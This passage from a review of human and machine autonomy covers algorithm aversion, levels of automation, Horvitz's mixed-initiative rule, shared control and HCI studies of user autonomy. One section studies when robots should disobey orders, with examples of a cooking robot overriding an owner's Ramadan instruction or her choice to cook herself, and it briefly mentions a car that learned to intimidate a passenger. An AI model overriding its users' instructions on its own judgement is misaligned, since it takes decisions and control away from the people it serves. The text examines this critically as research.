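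In a third study, 818 people first worked with the model under rules that Dietvorst and colleagues assigned. Those who could adjust its forecasts were more satisfied than those who could not, and people limited to adjustments of 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those with no limit. When they chose a method for a second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it without any changes, compared with 12% of those who had not. In that round, people who made limited adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used the model unchanged (18.2). Those who adjusted it freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own judgement by 24.5. Because people chose their own method, the groups may have differed in other ways.

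Reactance might explain why people avoid a model they cannot change, but Dietvorst and colleagues did not measure it. They suspect that people dislike being committed to errors they can foresee and want a chance to correct them. The preference also applies to human forecasts. In a further experiment, being able to adjust forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share of people who accepted another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who accepted an algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

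An employer could use this finding to get staff to rely on accurate forecasts, or to get them to accept a bad system by letting them make trivial changes. The participants were forecasting strangers' test scores for small bonuses, so the experiments don't show whether people would accept so little control over a decision about their own pay or medical treatment.

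## Machine autonomy: levels, kinds and rules for when to act

In the experiment with the simulated aircraft, the autopilot took over one step of the task at a time. Engineers have ranked machines in levels like these since the 1970s, and they use the levels to decide how a person and a machine should divide a task. They also need a rule for when the machine should act, ask or leave the user alone if it is unsure what the user wants, because the level doesn't specify this.

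### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale of machine autonomy came from undersea work. In the 1970s, commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate, and engineers hoped to send unmanned vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms instead. People on the surface could steer these vehicles, but they often had to contend with murky water and delayed signals. Nobody knew how to build a robot that could do the work alone, so engineers compromised by letting a computer do short parts of it under a person's supervision.

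At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an experimental system called SUPERMAN could take a nut off a bolt. The operator placed the mechanical hand on the nut and started the program. The computer gave the nut half a turn and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set limit, the nut was still on the thread, so the hand let go, went back and turned it again. Once the nut came free, the computer returned control to the operator, who could also take over at any moment by pulling the control stick.

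*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) ranked the ways of dividing such work in ten levels. The table follows the later wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) and adds the person's position in the loop.

| Level | What the computer does | The person's position |
|---|---|---|
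| 1 | Gives no help | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Out of the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Out of the loop |
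| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Out of the loop |

The levels are ranks and the steps between them are not equal, so a machine at level 8 does not have twice the autonomy of one at level 4. Moving from level 5 to level 6 gives the machine more authority, because it no longer needs the person's approval and can act unless the person objects. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards, so they measure information rather than authority. The format has still been popular, and similar scales now exist for cars and AI agents.

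### Four parts of a task

A single number poorly describes a machine that does one part of a task well and another part not at all. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore gave separate levels to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A smoke alarm gathers and analyses information without help, but leaves the people in the house to decide what to do and act. A garden sprinkler on a timer acts without help but gathers no information about the weather, so it waters the lawn every evening even when it is raining.

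Designers can then ask which functions to automate, and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted them to look first at the effects on people: how hard they have to think, whether they still know what is going on, whether they become complacent and whether they lose their skills. Designers would then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision would do. For example, they might let a computer monitor a chemical plant continuously but leave the decision to shut it down to an operator. In this scheme, automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so counting the tasks it takes over would not show its full effect.

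It is less clear that the levels predict how people will cope. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with complex technical systems, agree with the researcher David Kaber that models based on such levels may not describe what operators do outside artificial experiments. The models treat the operator mainly as somebody who processes information, but other things probably matter too. It is therefore safer to use the levels to describe a design than to predict its results.

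### Managing alone and choosing what to do

A machine can also become more autonomous in two different ways. Jeffrey Bradshaw and his colleagues, who work on teams of people and robots, distinguish between self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) and self-direction (the freedom to choose one's own goals). A toddler, for example, has a lot of self-direction but very little self-sufficiency.

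A machine described as "more autonomous" may be more self-sufficient or more self-directed. A robot vacuum that empties its own bin is more self-sufficient, and its owner simply has one less chore. A vacuum that chooses when to clean the bedroom is more self-directed, even if it still gets stuck and needs help. It has taken over a decision that its owner might have wanted to make.

Engineers can also give a machine more freedom than it is competent to handle, and it will then make mistakes that nobody is ready to correct. If they give it too little, it will keep needing permission for tasks it does perfectly well.

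### Six forms of robot autonomy

Kim and colleagues argue that robotics researchers leave out too much when they define autonomy only as independence from an operator. They propose six forms of autonomy. The numbers below show how many papers in their review defined autonomy in each way, and a paper could count towards several forms.

- Operational autonomy (178 papers) is the degree to which a robot runs without a human operator.
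- Intentional autonomy (3 papers) is the degree to which a robot works towards a goal that it represents internally. A robot that wanders about at random has none, although nobody is steering it.
- Shared autonomy (49 papers) is the degree to which a person and a robot both take a purposeful part while the robot runs.
- Non-deterministic autonomy (18 papers) is the degree to which programmers leave the robot's behaviour open beforehand. A robot with instructions to go forward one metre and turn left has little of it, and one that receives only a destination has more.
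- Cognitive autonomy (34 papers) covers perceiving, learning, reasoning and deciding. It includes moral reasoning and the ability to disregard a command.
- Physical autonomy (4 papers) covers movement and energy. A robot in a cage has little, while a drone that can recharge itself and stay in the air indefinitely has a lot.

Kim and colleagues put operational and intentional autonomy on the two axes of a graph. A teleoperated robot, which a person steers from a distance, is low on both, since it would sit idle without its operator. A drone swarm typically needs a lot of attention from its operator, so it is also low on operational autonomy, but it is high on intentional autonomy because the drones do much of the goal-directed work themselves. Older scales often split the work between person and robot, so that if the person does 90%, the robot does 10%. Such scales can't describe a person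 and a swarm that are both busy.

A robot vacuum has high operational autonomy. By Kim and colleagues' definition, its intentional autonomy should depend on the model. A vacuum that maps the floor and heads for the parts it has missed is pursuing a goal, whereas one that turns in a random direction whenever it hits a wall is closer to the wandering robot.

Some forms of machine autonomy are easier to define than to measure, as Kim and colleagues admit about non-deterministic autonomy. Researchers could count the conditions in a robot's code or the kinds of places it can work in, but the program would still determine what the robot does in each situation. This raises the question of whether a machine could ever direct itself as a person does.

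### Who sets a machine's ends

In *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, Pianca and Santucci (2022) distinguish automatic machines from autonomous ones. A driverless underground train is automatic, because it repeats a fixed sequence of actions. A machine starts to be autonomous when it learns for itself how to do a task its programmers have set. It is more autonomous if it can choose which tasks to work on, and more still if it can discover new ones. A fully autonomous machine would choose its final goals, the ones its other goals serve.

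Programmers were still setting those final goals when Pianca and Santucci wrote, but the goals can be very general. Some experimental robots are told, roughly, to be curious, and they find their own tasks as they explore.

Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, also treats machine autonomy as a matter of degree. He takes three measures from the philosopher Margaret Boden: how far a machine's own experience has shaped its behaviour, how far the behaviour arises within the machine instead of following an outside design, and how far the machine can reflect on its workings and change them. Simulated birds show how behaviour can arise without a central plan. Each bird keeps a certain distance from its neighbours and matches their speed, and together they form a flock that can steer around obstacles. Wheeler thinks full autonomy would also require a life-plan that the machine had arrived at itself and could revise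 in the light of experience. He does not rule this out, since computers can already update estimates in response to new evidence and might update values in a similar way.

Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that even a conscious robot that could reflect on its values might not be autonomous. They rely on a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but, after years of reflection, values many other things more than her work. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give Beth the same values as Ann. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her life when she reflects on it. Mele holds that Beth, unlike Ann, is not autonomous because of how she acquired her values.

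Hakli and Mäkelä think that a robot starts out in Beth's position. It may learn many things that its makers never expected, but it has to begin with some aim, such as maximising the score that a formula gives to outcomes. Without an aim it would do nothing, and so would never learn. Engineers choose this first aim, the robot cannot get rid of it, and any later aims grow out of it.

People do not choose where they start either, since their genes and parents largely determine it. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of cause matters. They imagine a soldier's son who takes on his father's values and becomes a mercenary, then grows sick of killing, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. His upbringing influenced him but left him able to reject it, whereas they think a robot cannot reject its basic aim in this way.

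A weakness of this reply is that Hakli and Mäkelä also accept Mele's view that an unshakeable value can undermine autonomy even if no agent put it there. People evolved to fear pain and love their children, and few could stop by trying. If people are still autonomous, it is presumably because they can revise enough of their other values. A robot that could revise as much would seem to have an equal claim to autonomy. On Christman's theory, the robot's autonomy would depend on whether it would reject its aim on learning where the aim came from, so a contented robot might count as autonomous.

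Philosophers also disagree about whether an intelligent machine would ever change its final goals. Pianca and Santucci describe Nick Bostrom's view that it would not, because changing them would be counterproductive. Wolfhart Totschnig objects that people change their final goals as they come to understand the world better, and that a machine might too.

A machine can come into conflict with a person without having goals of its own. The hypothetical car that learned to intimidate a nervous passenger was only trying to reach a destination that someone had given it.

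### Act, ask or do nothing

Machines that serve people often have to guess what those people want. In 1999, Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed a rule for such cases in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. In a mixed-initiative system, either the user or the program can start an action. Horvitz tried out his ideas in LookOut, a program that examined each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting or look at the calendar. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

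LookOut could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing. Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an action the user wants is worth 10 and one they do not want costs 40. Asking costs 2 because it interrupts them, and doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then:

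- acting is worth 10p − 40(1 − p), which equals 50p − 40
- asking is worth 10p − 2, because the interruption always costs 2 but the action follows only if the user says yes
- doing nothing is worth 0.

Asking is better than doing nothing when 10p − 2 is more than 0, which means p is above 0.2. Acting is better than asking when 50p − 40 is more than 10p − 2, which means p is above 0.95. The system should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.95, and act when p is above 0.95.

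| Probability that the user wants it | Value of acting | Value of asking | Value of doing nothing | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −35 | −1 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | −15 | 3 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 5 | 7 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.98 | 9 | 7.8 | 0 | Act |

If the system could not ask, it should act when p is above 0.8, where 50p − 40 becomes positive. Being able to ask makes it more cautious when p is between 0.8 and 0.95, and more helpful when p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

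The thresholds depend on how much harm a mistake does. If an unwanted action does only 5 units of harm, acting is worth 15p − 5, and the system should act whenever p is above 0.6. This is a reason to make actions easy to undo. Horvitz wanted users to be able to dismiss a service easily and correct its results, and wanted programs to do less when there was more uncertainty. If LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. The threshold also rises when the user is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted window does more harm then, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because a missed chance to help does more harm.

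In its usual form, the rule counts what users get but not whether they chose it. Suppose that making the choice oneself is worth 2, and that the user gets this benefit only when the system asks. Asking is then worth 10p − 2 + 2 = 10p. This is never less than the value of acting without asking (50p − 40) or of doing nothing (0), so the system should always ask. The conclusion is the same if the harm from a mistake is reduced to 5.

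A program that followed this advice would be unbearable, because at a probability of 0.01 it would ask a hundred questions to find one action that the user wanted. The calculation goes wrong partly because it gives every choice the same value. Taylor's example of traffic lights suggests that people care much more about some choices than others. The hundredth question of the day is probably more annoying than the first. The calculation also ignores that users can choose for themselves when the system does nothing, as LookOut's users could by clicking its icon. If choosing is worth only 1, the system should ask when the probability is between 0.1 and 0.975, and it should ask much less about matters that the user does not care about at all.

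Horvitz (2007) later wrote that such systems should take account of "human preferences about collaboration", which could include a person's wish to make the decision themselves. LookOut already let users set the values of the outcomes, or just the two thresholds, so those who preferred to be asked could set it to ask them. Whoever sets these numbers has much control over what the program does. A shop that earns money from every order has a reason to set the cost of an unwanted order too low.

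Mutlu, who teaches interaction design at the University of Wisconsin, still presents Horvitz's work to students as the foundational framework for systems that act without being asked. But a system that uses the rule depends on an accurate estimate of p, and a program with a year of data on how somebody schedules meetings may still get p wrong in the first week after they change jobs.

### Blending two commands

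Someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick gives it a continuous stream of small commands, and a computer can adjust each one as it arrives but has no time to ask first. Kim and colleagues call this simultaneous control. In exchanged control, the person and the robot take turns, as when an owner carries a robot vacuum from room to room and leaves it to clean each one.

A simple form of simultaneous control takes a weighted average of what the person and the machine would do:

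movement = (1 − a) × person's command + a × machine's command

The weight a runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine does. In work by the roboticists Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, the machine predicts what the person is trying to do, and the weight can depend on the level of confidence in that prediction. A person with a tremor might push the joystick roughly towards a cup, and the robot arm would move smoothly to the handle.

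Averaging can also produce movements that nobody wants. Suppose a woman moves the arm left at 4 centimetres a second to reach her glasses, while the computer has guessed that she wants the cup and would move right at 6. If a is 0.3, the arm moves left at 1 centimetre a second, which will feel sluggish to her. If a is 0.5, it moves right at 1 centimetre a second, against her command. If a is 0.4, the two commands cancel out and the arm stands still. She cannot see the weight, so she may not know whether the computer is counteracting her command or the arm is broken.

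People do not always prefer faster help. Shervin Javdani, Srinivasa and Andrew Bagnell compared this kind of blending with a method that considers all the goals a person might have, without first settling on one. People finished their tasks sooner with the newer method and used the joystick less, but their ratings of the two systems were mixed because some felt they had given up control in return for speed. Aman Behal's team studied people with spinal cord injuries who used a robot arm to fetch objects. The automatic mode took less effort, but those who controlled the arm manually were more satisfied.

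These results could mean that people value control for its own sake or that they do not trust the machine to guess correctly. Better predictions would help only with mistrust, so the two explanations call for different designs. In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, a tiny amount of control was enough for people to accept the machine's forecasts. This may not hold for arm movement, because a forecast is a single number, while a person moving an arm feels every correction as it happens.

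### When a robot should disobey

Dragan later worked with Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell on a more general version of the problem. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), they asked whether a robot should follow an order that it has reason to think is a mistake. They wrote that a self-driving car should give up control when its owner wants to take over in the snow, but perhaps not when a child switches to manual driving by accident.

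In their model, a person gives a robot one order after another, and each time the robot either follows the order or does something else. Both aim to get what the person prefers, but only the person knows what that is. Every action has features, which for a meal might be its taste, price and cooking time. The value of an action is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the weight the person gives it. The robot has to infer these weights from the orders.

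The person does not always order the best action. The probability of ordering an action a is proportional to exp(value of a / β), so the person is more likely to order better actions. β measures how prone to error the person is: when it is close to 0, the person nearly always orders the best action, and when it is very large, the orders are practically random.

Milli and colleagues define a robot's autonomy advantage as the extra value it can expect from choosing for itself instead of following the order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. They prove that an ideal robot, one that draws the right conclusions from every order so far and picks the action with the highest expected value, never has a negative advantage, because it can always follow the order and does something else only when the evidence favours it. Its advantage is positive unless the person never makes mistakes.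 For example, if a man has ordered black coffee every morning for a month and then, half asleep, orders six sugars, he would probably be happier with black coffee.

Milli and colleagues also ran simulations with ten possible actions and ten features. As the robot learned, it obeyed less, until it followed only orders to take the best action. It eventually gained more from ignoring people who made more mistakes, but this gain took longer to appear because the robot learned less from their orders about what they wanted.

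All this assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. Suppose a cooking robot's model covers taste, price and time but not religion, and its owner tells it not to make lunch during Ramadan. The robot has learned from earlier orders that the owner cares a lot about taste and little about price or time, so it treats this order as a mistake and makes lunch. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked features that the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Irrelevant features in the model did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still did better than the blindly obedient one.

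How the robot estimates the weights also matters. Milli and colleagues favour maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the person's orders most probable. A robot that uses it is at least as likely to follow the first order as any other robot that infers preferences. Unlike the ideal robot, it also behaves the same way if it is wrong about how error-prone the person is.

This method can also check the model. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in the simulations, and works out how often it would have followed each order if that order were all it knew. If the model is good, the robot should find that it would nearly always have obeyed. Otherwise, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. Robots with this check did better than others when the model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't. Milli and colleagues conclude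 that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

In their model, as in the usual form of Horvitz's rule, value comes from the action and not from having chosen it. Designers could add a person's wish to decide as another feature, but they would have to think to include it. Otherwise, when the owner tells the cooking robot to leave tonight's dinner to her, the robot may compare her cooking with its own and conclude that her instruction was a mistake.

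## Autonomy as an aim of interface design

An HCI researcher would probably see the cooking robot's mistake about dinner as a fault in its interface. The robot could ask before it starts cooking, or have a switch that lets its owner reserve an evening's cooking for herself. HCI researchers generally think that design can ease or worsen conflict between people and machines. For example, a video site can play the next video automatically only for viewers who turn autoplay on, or for all viewers until they find out how to turn it off.

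User control has been an aim of interface design for decades. In 1985 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman listed eight "golden rules" of interface design, one of which was to support users' sense that what happens depends on what they do. Computing researchers as a whole have paid more attention to machine autonomy. *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems*, by Calvo, Peters and colleagues, reports a 2019 search for "autonomy" in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, in which 90 of the 100 most cited papers were about machine autonomy.

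### What HCI papers mean by autonomy

Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 papers from 1990 to 2022. They searched a major HCI conference and several journals for "agency" and "autonomy", found 207 papers, and excluded 46 that did not discuss human agency or autonomy.

Only 58 of the 161 papers explicitly defined autonomy or agency, and some of the definitions explained little. One paper on video games defined autonomy as a sense of "freedom and autonomy" to play as desired. Many authors used the two words interchangeably or changed their meaning partway through a paper. In a paper on a two-player game, agency at first meant making decisions rather than carrying them out, but later the players who made the decisions wanted more agency in shooting monsters.

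Nearly all the authors treated autonomy as a good thing, but 57 papers left it unclear why. Another 90 pointed to benefits for users, such as better health or more enjoyable games, and 21 treated autonomy as valuable in itself. The reason matters when a designer could make people feel in control without giving them any control. A designer who thinks people have a right to run their own lives has reason to object to this, but one who values autonomy only because it makes games more fun does not.

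Some HCI researchers still mention agency and autonomy without examining them. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 HCI papers on AI and the self, lists threats to agency and autonomy as one of four kinds of ethical risk. Its selection rules excluded papers that mentioned greater agency only as a general benefit.

### Four distinctions

Bennett and colleagues want each researcher to state which aspect of autonomy is at issue, so that people who study, for example, dementia care and smart homes can learn from each other. They do not want researchers to abandon the broad terms or agree on one definition. They draw four distinctions, which most of the papers had left unstated.

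- Causing an outcome or expressing one's identity. A device can help a disabled person do more and still make them see themselves as dependent, if its designers ignored their culture and feelings.
- Experience or material power. In some experiments, electrical pulses moved people's muscles before they could respond to an event themselves. People felt more agency when the pulse came slightly later, although it still came before their own response and they had no more power over the movement.
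- Timescale. Some people with mild cognitive impairment let others block risky websites. They gave up some freedom in the moment so that they could go on using the web independently for longer.
- Independence or interdependence. One team adapted board games so that people with visual impairments could play without help. Another found that people felt more agency when posting online if they could see that others were active too.

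These distinctions make it easier to see what a study leaves out. Most of the 161 papers dealt with episodes lasting a few hours at most. None compared people's well-being or sense of self before and after using a technology, or tracked either over a long period. Claims that supporting autonomy would improve users' lives relied on research from other fields.

### Support at one level and loss at another

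METUX, short for "Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience", applies self-determination theory to technology at six levels. For a fitness tracker, adoption concerns why someone starts using it, such as because they want to or because their employer expects it. The interface consists of the tracker's buttons and settings. A task is a single thing the tracker does, such as counting steps, and a behaviour is the larger activity the task serves, here exercise. The last two levels are the user's life as a whole and society, including people who do not use the tracker.

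A user can like a fitness tracker's buttons and still resent having to walk 10,000 steps a day. Calvo and colleagues cite a study by Kerner and Goodyear in which adolescents were given fitness trackers and their autonomous motivation fell significantly over eight weeks. In focus groups, the participants described a short-lived boost in motivation that came from competition, guilt and pressure they put on themselves.

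The main example that Calvo and colleagues use is YouTube, as it worked around 2019. The table gives some of the effects they identify.

| Level | Support for autonomy | Threat to autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Most people use YouTube because they want to | Some video makers feel they have to, because it dominates the market |
| Interface | Viewers can jump back ten seconds or skip part of an advertisement | The next video plays automatically unless the viewer turns this off |
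| Task | Viewers can search an almost endless supply of videos | Misleading headlines get people to watch things they did not intend to |
| Behaviour | People can teach themselves or publish their own work | Features that hold attention make overuse more likely |
| Life | Some people earn a living from videos or take up yoga | Some people adopt extreme views or dangerous habits |
| Society | People can find others like themselves and organise | Disinformation spreads quickly |

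Suppose a student opens YouTube to watch a lecture for a course. He clicks on a recommended video, then another, and forgets about the lecture. The buttons all work as he wants and he chooses every video, so he has plenty of autonomy at the level of the interface. But he has less at the level of behaviour, because the recommendations divert him from what he set out to learn.

Calvo and colleagues also describe a viewer who "likes" a mildly bigoted video. The system then shows her similar videos, some more extreme. Each has thousands of likes, because the system has mostly shown it to people likely to approve. She may conclude that almost everybody holds these views. She feels free throughout, but Calvo and colleagues think the system has compromised her autonomy by hiding something that would probably have affected her judgement. Christman's test would give the same result if she would reject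 her new opinions on learning how she came to hold them. Calvo and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and do not measure how often this happens.

Calvo and colleagues say that autonomy requires the absence of deception, but METUX measures autonomy with questionnaires from self-determination theory, which record how autonomous users feel. Users who don't know they are being deceived might therefore report high autonomy. The viewer might give YouTube a high score, and the woman might do the same for the service that put paid placements in her meal plan.

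Bennett and colleagues complain that it is unclear why METUX divides experience into these levels. It also has no rule for weighing a gain at one level against a loss at another. In practice, it is useful for finding where a problem lies. For example, switching off automatic play would give viewers more control over the interface but would not help the woman who was recommended bigoted videos, because her problem comes from how the system chooses what to recommend.

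### High automation with high control

On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, a machine can do more only if the person controls less. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls the scale "mind-limiting" for this reason. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that designers should usually aim for high levels of both.

A phone camera is one of his examples. It sets the aperture and focus and corrects for shaking hands, while its owner frames the picture on the screen by moving or zooming and decides when to take it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the friend behind it, the owner can change the focus by tapping the friend on the screen.

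Shneiderman also compares four ways of giving a hospital patient morphine. A fixed-dose drip has little automation and gives the patient little control. A machine that sets the dose from body sensors is more automated but still gives her little control, and the sensors can't measure how much pain she feels. A trigger that she squeezes for more morphine gives her control with little automation, though it needs a lock, typically of 6 to 10 minutes between doses, to keep her from taking too much. He prefers a design with both a trigger and sensors, in which the patient requests relief, the machine calculates a safe dose, and she can find out why the dose is limited.

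The camera and the pain pump combine automation with user control by dividing decisions between the person and the machine. The patient knows how much pain she is in, and the pump can calculate what dose is safe. Where the two conflict, one still has to prevail, and the pump will not exceed its limit even if she wants more.

Sometimes there is also too little time to divide the decisions. An airbag has to inflate before the driver could decide anything. Shneiderman accepts this and places airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers in the part of his graph with high automation and low human control, because there is "no time for human intervention". In such cases the two axes are not independent, since an airbag that needed the driver's approval would inflate too late. People can still have some control in advance. For example, a cardiologist can adjust a pacemaker's settings, though this gives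 the patient no control over a particular heartbeat.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) uses the same graph but treats high autonomy with low human control as a fault, because it blurs responsibility and encourages people to trust machines too much. These worries are reasonable for software that advises a bank, but the same reasoning would count against airbags, which work only because nobody has to approve their deployment. Shneiderman's exception seems more sensible, especially as he asks for such devices to be tested extensively and monitored in use.

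Shneiderman thinks that human control should sometimes be limited. He approves of the lock on a self-cleaning oven, which keeps the door shut above 600°F (about 315°C). He also says that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. Until then, a company can claim that its product is high on both, and critics will find it hard to prove otherwise.

### Eight everyday applications

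Designers also need to know whether a feature works equally well in different settings. For *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions* (2021), Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues showed 328 people videos of somebody using eight fictitious applications that resembled familiar ones, such as Netflix, Twitter and Gmail.

Sankaran and colleagues varied whether the application explained its suggestions and whether it showed a notice of AI, which consisted of a brain-like icon and a message that the application was analysing data. This gave them four groups of 82 people. After each video, participants rated ten statements from 1 to 5. Five concerned autonomy, such as whether the system let the user be in control, and five concerned reactance, such as whether users might become angry at a restriction.

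| Application | Perceived autonomy | Reactance |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness coach | 3.88 | 2.57 |
| Car navigation | 3.81 | 2.58 |
| Email correction | 3.68 | 2.92 |
| Travel booking | 3.53 | 2.92 |
| Film recommendations | 3.52 | 2.89 |
| Online shopping | 3.51 | 3.03 |
| Thermostat | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Social media | 3.32 | 3.11 |

Social media had the lowest autonomy and the highest reactance. In their comments, participants called the feed invasive, worried about what it did with personal data, or complained that it limited users to certain topics. Low autonomy did not always come with high reactance. The thermostat ranked second to last for autonomy but had the third-lowest reactance, perhaps because people were unsure what temperature was best and did not mind leaving it to a machine.

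Across all eight applications, neither explanations nor the notice of AI had a clear effect on autonomy or reactance. The result for the notice means little, because participants hardly registered it. Those who saw it rated the presence of AI at 3.90, against 3.76 for those who did not. Participants did register the explanations (3.67 against 2.79), so the lack of a clear overall effect from these is more surprising.

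The effects of explanations varied between applications. For car navigation, explanations raised perceived autonomy by about half a point and lowered reactance by 0.36, but for the thermostat they increased reactance by about a quarter of a point. A notice that the system used AI similarly increased reactance to the film recommendations.

Sankaran and colleagues suggest that explanations matter more when advice has immediate consequences and the user has to act on it. The need to act fits the results better, because a thermostat's changes also have immediate consequences. A driver who learns that a road is closed can use this to decide whether to turn, but a person who learns why the thermostat changed the temperature has nothing to decide. If this is right, people might welcome the thermostat's explanation more when it comes with a button for changing the temperature back, though the experiment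 did not test this.

The evidence is limited because participants watched someone else and guessed how users would react, so they never lost any freedom themselves. The sample was also narrow, as about 58% were aged 18 to 24 and two-thirds were men. The fitness coach and social media scored only 0.56 points apart, and even social media scored above the midpoint of 3. Explanations and the notice of AI together accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in perceived autonomy. Adding the application to the analysis raised this to nearly 8%, so the application mattered more than either feature but left most of the variation unexplained.

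The applications also differed in design. The fitness coach let the user scroll down to other suggestions, while the social media feed narrowed what the user saw. A feed with an easy way to see everything might have scored better, so the low rating may reflect this feed's design as much as social media in general.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent research also suggests that the setting matters, though most of it concerns attitudes and preferences. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, argues that people form their views of AI partly by encountering it in particular areas of life. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that the amount of automation people wanted differed sharply across nine areas of work and everyday life, although about 88% of its respondents considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI.

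Preferences can also differ within a single setting. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) gives each function of an in-car assistant its own range of acceptable autonomy. On this approach, a designer would have to consider autonomy for each function rather than for the car as a whole. The ranges do not account for circumstances such as whether the car is driving itself or has passengers.

Someone can want a machine to do a task and still feel controlled when it does. Sankaran and colleagues called for a longer study in which people actually use the applications, but nobody seems to have published one that repeats their comparison.

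*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used four versions of a chatbot for only one kind of task, correcting factual errors in texts. The first version only helped with the errors. The second also added sources unasked. The third helped but also simplified the text unasked, which conflicted with the user's goal. The fourth did not help with the facts. Comparing the second and third versions makes it possible to separate a machine's initiative from whether that initiative suits the user. However, the questionnaires measured how cooperative the chatbot seemed, and a person may find a chatbot cooperative without feeling freer.

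## Does more machine autonomy mean less human autonomy?

Shneiderman's graph allows for machines that do a lot and still leave people in control, but many people assume that humans lose whatever autonomy machines gain. Formosa calls this a zero-sum view. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) calls the assumption a fallacy and, like Shneiderman, criticizes levels of automation for building it in. The assumption still influences discussions of AI risk. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to such risks, lists delegating key decisions to AI under loss of human autonomy.

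The zero-sum view rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Either the person or the machine makes each decision.
2. A person's autonomy grows with the share of decisions they make.
3. Delegation moves decisions from the person to the machine.

Therefore, more machine autonomy means less human autonomy. This conclusion also assumes that machines become more autonomous by taking over decisions that people used to make.

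### Deciding to delegate

Formosa cites the philosophers of technology Floridi and Cowls for the zero-sum view, but they are more cautious than the argument above. Their 2019 paper, *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, sorted 47 principles from six documents on AI ethics under five headings, including autonomy. They wrote that people who adopt AI willingly give up some of their power to decide, and that growing artificial autonomy "may undermine the flourishing of human autonomy". They were describing a risk that people might avoid. Their earlier paper, *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, even suggests that well-designed AI could expand human agency through the functions that people delegate to it.

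Floridi and Cowls call their remedy a "decide-to-delegate" model. People should keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves, and may delegate a decision when there is an overriding reason, such as better results. They should also be able to take it back, as a pilot does by turning off the autopilot. To choose well whether to delegate, they need to know how the machine would act in their place.

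Floridi and Cowls accept that human and machine autonomy trade off over each decision, since a pilot who has switched on the autopilot is not steering. They also want to restrict machine autonomy. But in their model, a pilot who chose the autopilot and can switch it off keeps the more important power to decide whether to use it.

### Decisions with two authors

People and machines can share some decisions, as with Shneiderman's pain pump, or the drone swarm and busy operator placed on Kim and colleagues' two axes. Many people seem to want this. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 289 American adults each judged nine tasks that an AI agent might do for them, such as booking travel or suggesting a diagnosis. In their written answers, they often favoured letting the agent do much of the work while they stayed involved, supervised it or had the final say.

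Some of these decisions can be split into smaller ones that each have a single maker, which a defender of the zero-sum view could point out. The patient decides when to ask for morphine, and the pump decides how much to give. The robot arm's decisions can't be split this way, because the arm blends two commands and may move at a speed that neither the person nor the computer chose. But the two weights in that formula add up to 1, so the person loses any influence the computer gains. So not every decision has a single maker, but a shared decision can still involve a trade-off between the person's influence and the machine's.

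People may also have less control than they appear to. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that having the final choice about whether to use an AI's text does not give people control over the action that follows from it. A tenant might ask an assistant to write to her landlord about a broken boiler, glance at the message and send it. Although she chose to send it, she may now be in a quarrel she would not have started.

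### Sally's tea and Sam's tie

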